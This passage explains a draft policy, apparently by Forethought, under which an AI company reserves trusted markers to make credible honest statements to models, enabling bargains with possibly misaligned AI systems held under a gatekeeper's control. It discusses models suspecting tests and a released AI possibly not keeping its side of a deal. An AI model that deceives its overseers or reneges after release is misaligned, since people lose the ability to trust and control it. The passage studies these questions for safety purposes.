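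Under the draft, which develops a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, an AI company would reserve a pair of markers for statements that a model needs to be able to trust. The company would promise never to intentionally deceive a model between those markers, with two exceptions. Its general training text could contain the markers alongside falsehoods, so that models would see real discussions of the policy. The company could also test some models with false marked statements if it had trained them to expect this. Only designated administrators could use the markers, and the company would filter the markers out of everything that customers type. Each quarter, an official would review every recorded use and publish a report on whether the company had complied.

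The company would have to train its models to recognise the markers, and couldn't remove evidence of its own violations from the training text. Except in some stress tests, it wouldn't make a false offer of cooperation to a model that didn't understand the policy. It would keep the weights of every model it released and records of experiments in which it had deceived a model, so that it could compensate the model later. The draft states only a broad intention to compensate, because Forethought hasn't worked out what would count as harm to an AI or what would make up for it.

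An AI might still suspect that the policy was another test. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake, and that advanced models could tell real conversations from invented ones. A sealed AI would have to judge this from the training text its makers gave it. Forethought also considered keeping the markers secret and publishing a code computed from them, which a model could use to check that a marker was genuine. But a model would probably need outside software to compute the code, and the company could fake the software's output.

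If the policy worked, the gatekeeper could credibly promise to spare an AI that admitted to being misaligned, which would reduce a weakness in her own threats. The same markers could also make her threats more believable, for example by confirming that an automatic trigger exists.

However, the policy binds only the company, so it gives the AI a reason to believe people without giving them any new reason to believe the AI. This is enough for a bargain in which the AI goes first and people can check what it supplies, such as a proof, before they give anything in return. If they have to release the AI first, the policy gives them no assurance that it will do its part afterwards.
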